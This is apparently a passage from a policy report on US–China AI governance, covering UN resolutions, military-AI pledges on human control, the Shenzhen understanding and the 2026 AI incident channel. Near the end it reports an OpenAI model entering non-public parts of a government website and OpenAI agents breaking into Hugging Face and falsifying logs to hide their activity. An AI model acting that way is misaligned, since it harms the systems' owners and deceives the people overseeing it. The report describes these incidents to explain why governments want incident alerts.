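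The United States signed the New Delhi text but not the Paris one, although the two asked for about equally little, so avoiding binding commitments cannot be its only reason for refusing a text. New Delhi's theme of spreading AI suited a government that wants to sell American AI abroad, while the Paris statement's language on sustainability and inclusion was out of favour in Washington. Relations with the host may also have counted.

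### The UN's scientific panel

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI through resolution 79/325. According to Leila Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington, the panel's 40 members come from universities, companies, governments and civil society, serve for three years, and publish an annual assessment of AI's risks and opportunities. The same resolution set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others can discuss policy.

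Governments negotiated the resolution through several drafts. According to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, the third version added open-source software and open AI models to the topics of the dialogue, had the meetings alternate between Geneva and New York, and provided for a separate resolution on AI governance before a UN review in 2027. The last provision would have given a government wary of UN rules some reason to worry about what might follow. Even so, the Assembly adopted the final resolution without a vote, so the United States did not block the panel's creation.

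The United States objected when the General Assembly appointed the members of the UN's AI panel on 12 February 2026. The vote was 117 to two, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. China voted in favour, as did Russia and America's European allies, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, regretted that anyone had called for a vote. The G77's *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) welcomed the Secretary-General's list and stressed that selection should be merit-based as well as regionally diverse.

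The panel can publish findings but cannot regulate anyone. Secretary-General António Guterres said it would let all countries take part "on an equal footing" whatever their technological capacity, as quoted in Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The United States, which has the leading AI companies, may not find equal footing attractive. An American administration could also fear that the panel's findings would become the basis for later rules.

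The vote matches Kratsios's September 2025 statement to the Security Council, in which he rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. The United States objects to governing AI through the UN but not to talking with China, since Trump agreed to a bilateral channel for AI incidents seven months after the vote.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China wants a new institution as well as a larger role for the UN. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. Xi promoted the idea to Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea that autumn. The organisation would help countries coordinate their rules and standards, and it would give developing countries better access to AI. Resolution 78/311 has the same aims, but the new organisation would be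 based in China, and the Chinese government would strongly influence its agenda from the start.

This proposal is in some tension with China's view that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI. Chinese officials present the organisation as a complement to the UN. That could be accurate if it concentrates on training and access to computing power, which the UN has little money to provide. If it began to set technical standards, it would compete with existing bodies, and governments would have to choose between them.

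The United States has responded by rejecting international control over AI in general and making a rival offer, the export packages already announced in the White House's action plan. Both governments are therefore courting the same countries. China offers them membership in an organisation and cheap open models, while the United States offers them the best hardware and software on commercial terms. A country could accept both offers, which may be why many developing countries co-sponsored both UN resolutions in 2024.

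### Military AI

Governments have dealt with military uses separately because the civil texts leave them out. The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The first, in The Hague in February 2023, ended with a short Call to Action that both the United States and China endorsed. It urges responsible use of military AI and further discussion, but does not specify which uses are irresponsible.

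At the same summit, the United States presented its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Governments that endorse it say they will keep military AI within international law, have senior officials oversee the most consequential applications, test systems thoroughly, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Nearly 60 states have endorsed the declaration. China has not, even after the United States removed the passage on nuclear weapons. China may have disliked the content, but endorsing the declaration would also have meant joining a list that the US State Department drew up and maintained.

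The second REAIM summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a more detailed Blueprint for Action, which includes a passage on keeping humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. About 60 countries endorsed it, including the United States but not China. Two months later, in Lima, Xi and Biden agreed on a sentence about the same principle, so China probably didn't object to the principle itself. It may have objected to other parts of the blueprint, or preferred to make the statement directly to Washington, which could signal respect between equals.

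In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the summit's closing declaration. Neither the United States nor China did, although both had endorsed a less demanding text at the first summit three years earlier. Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, called the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want limits on military AI but fear that a rival will gain by ignoring them. This corresponds to the version of the table in the opening section with a payoff of 5.

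#### Votes in the General Assembly

In July 2024 Fu said that China was "in broad support" of a plan by some countries for a General Assembly resolution on military AI. The Assembly adopted the resolution that December as 79/239, with the United States and China voting in favour and Russia and North Korea against. It affirms that international law applies to military AI and asks the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. Three months before the vote, China had refused to back the Seoul blueprint, which was led by the same two countries as the resolution. The resolution was vaguer and came from the UN, and either difference could explain why China supported it.

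Late in 2025 the UN General Assembly voted on a resolution about the risks of integrating AI into the command and control of nuclear weapons. The United States voted against it, along with Russia and most other nuclear-armed states. American policy already required human control of nuclear decisions, and the United States had stated that principle jointly with China, but it did not want the Assembly to take up the subject.

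#### The autonomous weapons talks in Geneva

Governments are holding separate talks in Geneva on weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. The talks fall under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Participants decide by consensus, so any of them can block a decision.

China has said that it supports a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. In a working paper from 2022 it listed five characteristics that such a weapon has:

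- It is lethal.
- It operates with no human intervention or control during the whole task.
- Nobody can stop it after it starts.
- It kills indiscriminately, whatever the conditions or targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and can expand its abilities beyond what humans expect.

China's ban would cover only weapons that meet all five conditions. A drone that finds and attacks vehicles by itself, but that its operator can call back, fails the third condition. A drone that nobody can recall but that attacks only enemy tanks fails the fourth. The laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks, and few commanders would want a weapon that they could not stop. China could therefore accept a ban that uses this definition and give up hardly anything that a modern army is likely to build.

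The United States has kept a similar freedom of action by different means. It has long opposed a new treaty on autonomous weapons and prefers voluntary standards. Its own military policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which leaves commanders to decide how much is appropriate. When the General Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, the United States voted in favour and China abstained. The United States was supporting discussion of the subject, not a ban, so the two countries' positions have similar effects despite their different votes.

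#### The China–Netherlands statement

On 25 November 2026 Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi and his Dutch counterpart, Tom Berendsen, issued a joint statement in Beijing. According to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, which relied on a Xinhua report, the ministers supported stronger multilateral governance of military AI and an appropriate role for the UN. They also agreed to hold consultations on arms control.

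The Netherlands, a partner in this effort, founded the REAIM summits, whose last two declarations China refused to endorse. The Dutch company ASML makes chip-manufacturing machines that American restrictions keep from Chinese customers. Huang Jing, a professor at Shanghai International Studies University, called the inclusion of military AI a very positive signal, according to the Egyptian outlet El Balad's summary of South China Morning Post coverage. John Gong, an economist at a Beijing university, said in the same coverage that Europe does not want to be left out of decisions about AI governance and has grown more reserved about unilateral American decisions.

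El Balad describes the statement as an agreement that the world needs international rules for military AI. United Daily News reports a weaker wording, "governance", which can mean rules but can also mean further talks. The ministers apparently did not mention REAIM, autonomous weapons or any specific limit. China was repeating its existing position, but this time a NATO member joined it.

### Agreement or wording too general to refuse

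General wording explains why both countries backed many of these texts. The Hague's Call to Action, resolution 79/239 and the New Delhi declaration all allow governments to continue their existing practices. China backed neither the two Seoul texts nor the Political Declaration, which are more specific about dangers or military practice.

Since 2025, the United States has rejected the Paris statement and the appointment of the scientific panel, though neither required anything difficult of it. So status and choice of forum seem to matter at least as much as content. The Trump administration does not want the UN to become the place where governments decide about AI, and China is reluctant to join lists drawn up by Washington or its allies. This would also explain why each government could accept in a bilateral statement what it had turned down in a larger group.

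The United States and China each supported some passages on their own understanding of them, and would apply them differently. This is clearly true of a "non-discriminatory business environment", since Fu used the phrase to condemn an American rule that the Treasury issued anyway. It is also true of the human rights passage in resolution 78/265, because Washington criticises Chinese surveillance that Beijing considers lawful.

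The overlap looks more genuine on other subjects. Resolution 78/265 encourages testing AI systems and reporting incidents, and both countries later included testing and incident response in their own plans, where neither needed to please the other. The resolution was probably not why they did so. But when officials in both countries already want something for domestic reasons, shared wording gives them a starting point, as it may have done for the incident channel.

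## Human control of nuclear weapons and of military AI: Lima 2024 and Shenzhen 2026

President Biden and President Xi met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. According to the White House, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also stressed that both countries should consider the risks of military AI and develop it prudently and responsibly. This was the two countries' first such statement, and it was more specific than most of the international texts they had both backed.

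"The Lima statement" is shorthand for a commitment that the US and Chinese governments each put in their own readouts. Biden and Xi did not sign a joint document. *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí duy trì*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai, gives the White House wording and adds that the Chinese summary repeated the point. This match is the best evidence that Xi accepted the commitment. The two governments' readouts of the Geneva talks six months earlier had hardly overlapped.

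The presidents affirmed a "need" for human control but did not promise any particular step to meet it. They also did not define human control or provide a way for either country to check what the other does.

### Earlier pledges and China's reluctance

The United States, Britain and France had already made similar pledges on their own. The Biden administration's Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the main public statement of American nuclear policy, promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons or stop using them. In June 2022, Britain had promised to keep human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times. The three countries also made a joint pledge, again covering actions that inform or execute a decision, in a working paper for the 2022 conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation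 Treaty.

China took longer to agree. In May 2024, twelve days before the Geneva talks, Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, publicly asked China and Russia to make the same commitment. Beijing still had not accepted the American position in late June, and in July it suspended its arms control talks with the United States to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. In September it declined to endorse the Seoul text on military AI, which included the same principle.

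China has never fully explained its reluctance. It has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and its officials may have thought this already went further than the American pledge. China also has a much smaller arsenal than the United States or Russia, and has tended to see arms control talks as a way for the two larger powers to hold it back. *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says* (Tang 2026) reports the Pentagon's estimate that China had a little over 600 warheads through 2024 and will have more than 1,000 by 2030. China is expanding its arsenal and discloses little about its command system, so it has reason to avoid promises that invite questions about that system.

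The Lima wording may have been easier to accept because it was narrower. Biden and Xi mentioned only the decision to use nuclear weapons, whereas the three Western governments had also covered the actions that inform and carry out that decision. No negotiator has confirmed that Beijing insisted on the shorter version.

### Which part of a nuclear decision the Lima statement covers

AI could play a part at each step leading to a nuclear launch. Satellites and radars pick up signs of a possible attack, officers judge whether the signs are real, and commanders advise the leader on how to respond. If the leader decides to launch, staff send out an order, and crews authenticate it and fire the weapons.

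| Step | What AI could do | Lima, 2024 | US, British and French pledge, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Pick out possible missiles from satellite and radar data | Not covered | Covered if critical to informing the decision |
| Warning | Estimate how likely it is that an attack is real | Not covered | Covered if critical to informing the decision |
| Advice | Rank the leader's options and predict the enemy's response | Not covered | Covered if critical to informing the decision |
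| Decision | Choose whether to launch | Covered | Covered |
| Order and launch | Send the order or fire the weapons | Unclear | Covered if critical to executing the decision |

The Lima statement clearly covers one of the five steps. Letting a machine launch missiles by itself would violate it, but using a machine to warn the president of an attack would not, even if the warning was wrong and led the president to order a launch.

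A false alarm in 1983 shows why the steps before a launch decision matter. On 26 September, Soviet satellites reported five American missiles heading for the Soviet Union. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged the warning to be false and told his superiors. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered it. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, so a rule that covered only the launch decision would not have required a person in his job.

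A very accurate AI system could still mislead the person who has the final say. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a real attack on any day is one in a million, and that an AI warning system detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on only one peaceful day in 100,000. Over 100 million days, we would expect it to detect 99 attacks and raise about 1,000 false alarms. When the alarm sounds, the chance that the attack is real is 99 out of 1,099, or about 9%. A leader who had heard that the system was "99% accurate" might think an attack was almost certain. Land-based missiles would arrive in perhaps half an hour, and missiles from a nearby submarine sooner, so there would be little time to explain the mistake.

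This concern is practical because the American military wants to use AI in the earlier steps. In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said that AI would help commanders make decisions about nuclear forces but must never make those decisions itself. That position is consistent with the Lima statement. Whether it also meets the broader 2022 pledge depends on how much people must check a warning produced by an AI system to keep a human in the loop.

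Even the decision step has a gap, because a leader could order in advance that weapons launch automatically if a warning passed some threshold. Defenders of such a system could say that a human made the decision by giving that order. Most people would probably not call this human control, but neither government has publicly ruled out the interpretation.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, in southern China, on 19 November 2026, around another Asia-Pacific summit. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the American television channel CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. His remarks, which appear in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, include three descriptions of it:

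- Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- "No major military operation" should be launched without a human being involved.

These descriptions differ a lot in scope. The first covers small decisions as well as large ones, the second only major actions, and the third only the launch of a major operation. Bessent's interview remarks can't fairly be read as strictly as treaty text, but they are the only detailed account of the understanding that either government has given.

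Trump described the outcome differently. On the same day he told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but he did not explain what they would be, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He also told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as Frudd reports in *Bessent* (2026). He did not mention the military in either remark. Trump may have meant the same understanding as Bessent, or a separate plan for rules on civilian AI. The White House did not respond when The Epoch Times, which published Frudd's article, asked for more details.

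#### The Chinese account

VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included the understanding. The closest Chinese statement is a remark by Xi, reported by the state newspaper Global Times (2026), which cites the official news agency Xinhua. Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The newspaper presents this as Xi's view, not as something Trump agreed to, and does not connect it with military decisions.

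Xi had already made nearly the same remark at the White House on 24 September, when he said that both countries had a responsibility to keep the development of AI "always under human control", according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’*. The phrase is broad enough to cover any use of AI, civilian or military.

On 26 November, a journalist asked China's defence ministry whether China would welcome a visit from the US defence secretary after the Shenzhen meeting. In the ministry's transcript, 国防部 (2026), the spokesman Chen Xi replied that the two militaries had kept up regular exchanges and that China would work with the United States to carry out the presidents' "important consensus". He did not mention AI, but he was not asked about it directly, so his answer is only weak evidence that the ministry was avoiding the subject.

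No Chinese confirmation of Bessent's account had been found by 4 December, nor had any later text setting out the understanding. In late November, TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government had explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

The public record does not show whether the leaders discussed weapons directly. Xi may have repeated his general phrase and Trump agreed, after which Bessent described the exchange in more military terms than either leader had used. Or the leaders may have discussed weapons directly and the Chinese side left this out of its account. Beijing would have little reason to reject the principle, because its defence ministry had said something similar in March, as described below. But China's general support for the principle does not establish that Xi made a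 commitment to Trump.

### Lima and Shenzhen compared

| | Lima, 2024 | Shenzhen, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The decision to use nuclear weapons | "Major military actions" or, in one description, any military decision by AI |
| Role of humans | "Control" | "Involved" |
| American source | White House readout | Treasury Secretary's television interview |
| Chinese source | Official summary that repeats the point | Xi's general remark about human control of AI |
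| Joint document | None | None |
| Main uncertainty | Whether it covers warning and advice | What counts as "major", and what China accepted |

The understanding reached in Shenzhen would cover far more than the Lima statement, because militaries use AI in many decisions that have nothing to do with nuclear weapons. But it is much less certain, because one American official described it orally afterward, whereas both governments put the same narrow point in writing in Lima.

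"Involved" is also weaker than "control". An officer who presses a button whenever a computer recommends an attack is involved in the decision, but does not control it if he or she lacks the time or information to disagree. The choice of spokesman matters less, given Bessent's large role in dealings with China, though a statement from the Pentagon would have been better evidence that the American military intended to follow the understanding.

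#### The nuclear declaration with Russia

After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Russian President Vladimir Putin joined them for the first meeting of all three leaders, and the three largest nuclear powers issued a written declaration. The four points in Global Times' *Full text* (2026) concern United Nations reform, refined petroleum supplies, state officials' immunity from international courts, and nuclear risks. The declaration does not mention AI.

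The leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a sentence Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed on in 1985. They also promised talks on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. According to *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026), the three governments published almost identical versions of the declaration, which differ mainly in the order in which they list the leaders and countries.

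American and Chinese officials agreed on a text in Shenzhen on the same day that Trump and Xi discussed AI, so a shortage of time is a less likely explanation for the lack of a written understanding on military AI. Still, the leaders may have discussed the subject too late for officials to draft anything, or one government may have preferred not to put it in writing. The three-way declaration may leave out AI partly because of Russia, which voted against the UN resolution on military AI in 2024 and was not part of the Lima statement.

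The promised dialogue could still take up AI. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests early steps including advance notice of missile launches and a Chinese centre for urgent messages about nuclear risks, like those the United States and Russia have. Both would help people check a machine's warning. If China had announced a missile test, for example, American officers would have a reason to doubt an AI system that classified the launch as an attack. The council notes that the United States and Russia notify each other of missile launches, as do China and Russia, but the United States and China have no such agreement. China did voluntarily notify Washington of missile tests in the Pacific in 2024 and 2026.

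### What counts as a major military action

An example shows the difficulty with the word "major". Suppose an American destroyer in the western Pacific detects 40 unidentified drones five kilometres away, approaching at 50 metres per second. They will reach the ship in 100 seconds. The destroyer carries a swarm of small interceptor drones that can find targets and collide with them. An officer who has to approve each interception will have two and a half seconds for each one.

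The captain has several ways of using the swarm. The table tests four of them against Bessent's three descriptions.

| How the swarm works | Humans involved in "any military decisions" | AI not "autonomous for major military actions" | Humans involved in launching any "major military operation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| An officer approves every target | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| The captain switches the swarm on and it chooses which drones to hit | Allowed only if switching it on is enough | Allowed if the defence is not "major" | Allowed |
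| The swarm launches itself if nobody responds within ten seconds | Not allowed | Depends on "major" | Depends on "major" |
| The captain switches the swarm on, and it follows the drones back to a crewed ship and attacks it | Allowed only if switching it on is enough | Probably not allowed | Allowed on a literal reading |

The case in the last row is the most dangerous. The captain meant to stop some drones, but the swarm attacked a ship with people on it. This was acceptable under a literal reading of Bessent's third description, because a human was involved in launching the operation, which only later became an attack on a crewed ship.

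Governments could define "major" by the number of weapons, but then a single drone attack on an admiral's ship would be minor. They could include any attack likely to kill people, but this would also cover small skirmishes in which both militaries want to react quickly. Or they could use the risk of starting a war. That test seems closest to what the two presidents would care about, but the risk is hard to judge in advance, particularly for a machine. If the crewed ship in the example were Chinese, Beijing would certainly call the attack major, while Washington might describe it as part of a ship's self-defence. The two governments would be most likely to disagree about the definition during a crisis, when they needed it.

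American and Chinese officers could discuss this at their regular talks on safety at sea. They met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. According to the transcript from China's Ministry of National Defense, they reviewed how well both sides had followed their rules for encounters between ships and aircraft, and chose topics for 2027. Chen did not list autonomous weapons among the subjects. Officers who negotiate how close ships may come to each other are well placed to discuss what a defensive swarm may do. They could begin with a narrow rule, such as a ban on swarms attacking crewed vessels without a new human order.

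### What the two militaries do

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It does not ban these weapons but requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and realistic testing. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before the military uses them, although the deputy secretary can waive the review in urgent cases.

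One exemption from this special review covers weapons that defend a crewed ship or base against a sudden or very large attack, as long as a person supervises them and they attack objects rather than people. The swarm in the second row of the table would probably qualify, but the one in the fourth row probably would not, because it attacked a crewed ship. The directive also excludes cyber operations, so it would not cover an AI agent that attacked another country's computer networks.

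Both navies have used automated defences for decades. American warships carry the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can find and shoot at incoming missiles by itself when its crew puts it in automatic mode. Chinese warships carry similar guns, and neither navy is likely to give them up. Bessent's broadest description, in which humans are involved in every military decision, therefore fits current practice only if switching a system on counts as involvement.

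On 30 September 2026, less than two months before Shenzhen, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would expand the American military's use of AI and drones, according to Frudd. The new command would not necessarily contradict the understanding, since a drone can fly and find targets by itself while a person decides whether it attacks. But it makes the definition of "major" matter more in practice, because the definition could apply to more autonomous systems.

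The directive is Pentagon policy, so an administration can change it without Congress's approval. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills meant to preserve human accountability and judgment as the military adopts AI. Frudd reports that neither has passed.

#### What outsiders know about China's military

China has not published a comparable rule, and outsiders know much less about its practice. The Straits Times' *China defence minister urges nations to step up AI oversight* reports that it is unclear which AI models the People's Liberation Army uses. The army is clearly interested in them, though, since at least seven university laboratories that support the armed forces have tried to obtain advanced Nvidia chips.

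Several sources suggest that the Chinese military wants AI to help with decisions. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, told VOA that the military has tried to use AI to make decisions faster and so act before its opponents. In October 2025 Reuters reported that researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed their system, built on a DeepSeek model, could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. This does not show that commanders use the system. Georgetown's Sam Bresnick reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles and found, in a study published in 2024, that Chinese defence experts also doubted whether AI would be reliable enough in war. These sources provide decent evidence of what the Chinese military wants, but little about which decisions it has given to machines.

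Chinese officials have been more willing to talk about American practice. In March 2026 the defence ministry spokesman Jiang Bin criticised reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted access to American companies' AI. TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits* quotes him as saying that weapon systems "must be put under human control" and warning against "allowing AI to excessively affect war decisions". In the Chinese text quoted by the Hong Kong news service etnet in *【大國博弈】劍指美國AI軍事化，中國國防部：反對利用AI損害他國主權和領土安全*, he also said that humans should lead (由人主導) military uses of AI.

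Jiang's warning about influence goes further than the Lima statement because it applies to AI that advises commanders as well as AI that fires weapons. It would also apply to the systems that Liao says the Chinese military wants. Liao argued that without clear limits, commanders under the pressure of war could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. Both militaries face this risk, and a rule that only requires a human to be involved would do little to prevent it.

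### Whether it matters to say it jointly

The two statements arguably only put into words what both governments were already doing. The United States had promised human control of nuclear weapons two years before Lima. There is no public evidence that China was planning to let a machine launch its missiles, and such a plan would be surprising given the Communist Party's tight control over the military. No leader has an obvious reason to give up the power to start a nuclear war. Shenzhen is open to the same criticism, since neither government had announced plans to let AI begin major operations by itself. Bessent said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition", which suggests that he did not expect it to restrict the American military.

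But a government may want reassurance even about something its rival is unlikely to do. The security dilemma applies here too, since either military might automate its nuclear forces for fear that the other would do so first. With a joint statement, planners in each country know that the other country's leader has publicly rejected such automation. Officials who oppose it can also argue that a proposed system would break their own president's word. China's earlier refusals suggest that its agreement had some value too, since Beijing could easily have accepted a trivial sentence when the Americans first asked.

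The reassurance is limited because neither country can inspect the other's software. A missile force under human control looks the same from a satellite as one that a computer can launch. Counting missiles is much easier than checking the code that controls them, and a government could change that code overnight. The later section on non-binding commitments covers how much a promise can signal in these conditions.

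This argument supports Lima more than Shenzhen. A joint statement is valuable because both governments make it where the other, and their own officials, can see it. If Beijing seemed to be backing away after Lima, an American diplomat could point to China's own summary. After Shenzhen, the diplomat would have to cite an American interview, and a Chinese counterpart could reply that Xi had spoken only about AI in general.

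The two governments could fix this without a treaty by including the same sentence about major military actions in their readouts of the next meeting, as they did with nuclear weapons in Lima. An agreed definition of "major" would be more useful, but it would take longer, and officers from both militaries would have to help write it.

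## The AI incident channel and official dialogue agreed in 2026

Unlike the Shenzhen understanding on military AI, the incident channel appears in written statements from both governments. They announced it in September 2026, within a day of each other and in almost the same words. But neither has explained how it would work, and a warning could fail at several points between a company's engineers and the foreign officials who need it.

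### From Beijing in May to Manhattan in September

On the Sunday before Trump's state visit to Beijing in May, a senior American official told reporters that the White House wanted a channel for communication on AI like those in other areas, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*. On AI, the visit produced only an agreement to talk. Bessent mentioned it first, and Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, confirmed his remarks on 19 May, as The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance* reports. In Xinhua's account of the briefing, Guo gave no date for the dialogue and did not mention an emergency channel. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Junmin Wang, a sociologist at the University of Memphis, called the summit "almost unfruitful" on science and technology.

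Two incidents that summer showed what kind of events a channel might handle. In June, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government website for health statistics. This happened during an internal training and evaluation exercise, and OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face and falsified logs to try to hide their activity, VOA reports.

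Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials on 20 September, a few days before Xi arrived at the White House. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice Premier He Lifeng and trade negotiator Li Chenggang at JPMorgan's Manhattan headquarters. Under Bessent's proposal, each government would notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to be national security events. He presented it as a way of communicating rather than a treaty.

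Greer said that export controls on AI chips and chip-making equipment were not part of the talks. American officials had also excluded the subject before the 2024 Geneva talks, but the Chinese delegation raised it there. This time Beijing agreed to a channel within a week without obtaining any change to the controls. The Americans had also planned to ask AI laboratories in both countries to share information about threats, according to a Nikkei report that Stanciuc cites. Neither government included this in its statement after the summit.

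Chinese officials initially disclosed little about the Manhattan talks. The official readout, published in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), has one sentence on AI and does not mention Bessent's proposal. On 24 September, China's Ministry of Commerce described the talks as the first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

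In Geneva, security and technology officials led for the Americans, but by 2026 economic officials led for both sides. This is closer to the Chinese approach, which treats the AI dialogue as one support for the wider relationship. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* compares this approach to the two countries' past climate talks. Leadership by economic officials gives the dialogue senior sponsors who meet often, but it also exposes the dialogue to trade disputes, and the current tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027.

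### What the governments announced in Washington

Trump seemed to want less than Bessent had proposed. Before the summit, he wrote that super intelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and he claimed that China felt the same, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The two governments still agreed on a dialogue and a channel.

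The White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September. China published its version the next day through Xinhua, titled *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The American wording in the table comes from The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

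| | American fact sheet | Chinese statement |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Agreement on the name "super intelligence" | Yes | Not mentioned |
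| Definition of an incident | None | None |
| Office responsible for the channel | None | None |
| Date for the channel to start | None | None |

These texts match each other much more closely than the two readouts from Geneva, so officials probably negotiated the passage together. Both governments refer to a "next" exchange, which suggests they count the Manhattan talks as the first. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other.

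The obvious difference is what the two sides call AI. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes the intelligence sound fake. After the talks he wrote that Xi "seemed to like" his alternative, and the White House presented this as an agreement between the two leaders. China's foreign ministry was more careful, saying that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and Chinese officials have continued to say "AI".

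The difference has little effect for now, because the Trump administration uses "SI" for AI in general. It could matter if an American official later argued that an accident involving an ordinary program was not an SI incident, while a Chinese official insisted that it was an AI incident. A shared definition of "incident" would prevent this argument, whichever name each side used.

According to the Chinese statement, the two armed forces also agreed to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". It is unclear whether a warning about a malfunctioning military AI system would go through this military arrangement or the AI channel.

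CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups might stop disputes from escalating. McGuire told a panel at the Council on Foreign Relations that these limited results might be close to the most the current relationship could support.

### Whether the November exchange took place

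Bessent said on 10 November that the Shenzhen summit would "advance" the dialogue. He expected the two sides to discuss testing methods and ways to keep human judgment in command. EconoTimes notes that China's public summary did not list those subjects. As of 17 November, two days before the leaders met, the governments had not announced a separate date for the dialogue.

The leaders' meeting in Shenzhen lasted about an hour and also covered trade, drugs, migration, fraud and Taiwan. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) has one sentence on AI, which reports Xi's remark about safety risks and human control. It does not mention the AI dialogue or the incident channel.

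The record is clearer for the new Board of Trade, which is to negotiate tariff cuts. Its members first met by video on 13 November, and China's Ministry of Commerce announced the meeting on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. A working group on agriculture had already been set up under the board and was due to meet soon.

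The public record does not establish that AI officials met separately in November. They may have met without announcing it, but more likely the two governments regarded the conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange. The Korea Times had interpreted the American fact sheet that way in September, and VOA had expected the talks around or during the summit. If the Shenzhen conversation was the exchange, the leaders kept to the date but were very unlikely to have had time to compare methods for testing AI models.

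Trump spoke of joint guardrails the day after Shenzhen and added, "Whoever wins SI wins." In Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), the economist Cui Fan concludes that Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. An incident channel suits that aim better than most forms of cooperation, because a government can warn its rival about an accident without helping it build better models.

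### How a warning would have to travel

According to EconoTimes, Bessent expects the channel to let each government quickly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own country's models. A company would first have to detect the incident and report it to its government. Officials would then have to decide that it is serious enough to warn the other government, and some office would have to send the warning to a counterpart who knows how to reply.

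#### The company finds out

A company can take days to discover that its own AI agents have carried out an attack. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack, according to its August technical report on the incident. If the victim had been a Chinese company, Beijing could have known about the attack for days before anyone in the United States could explain it.

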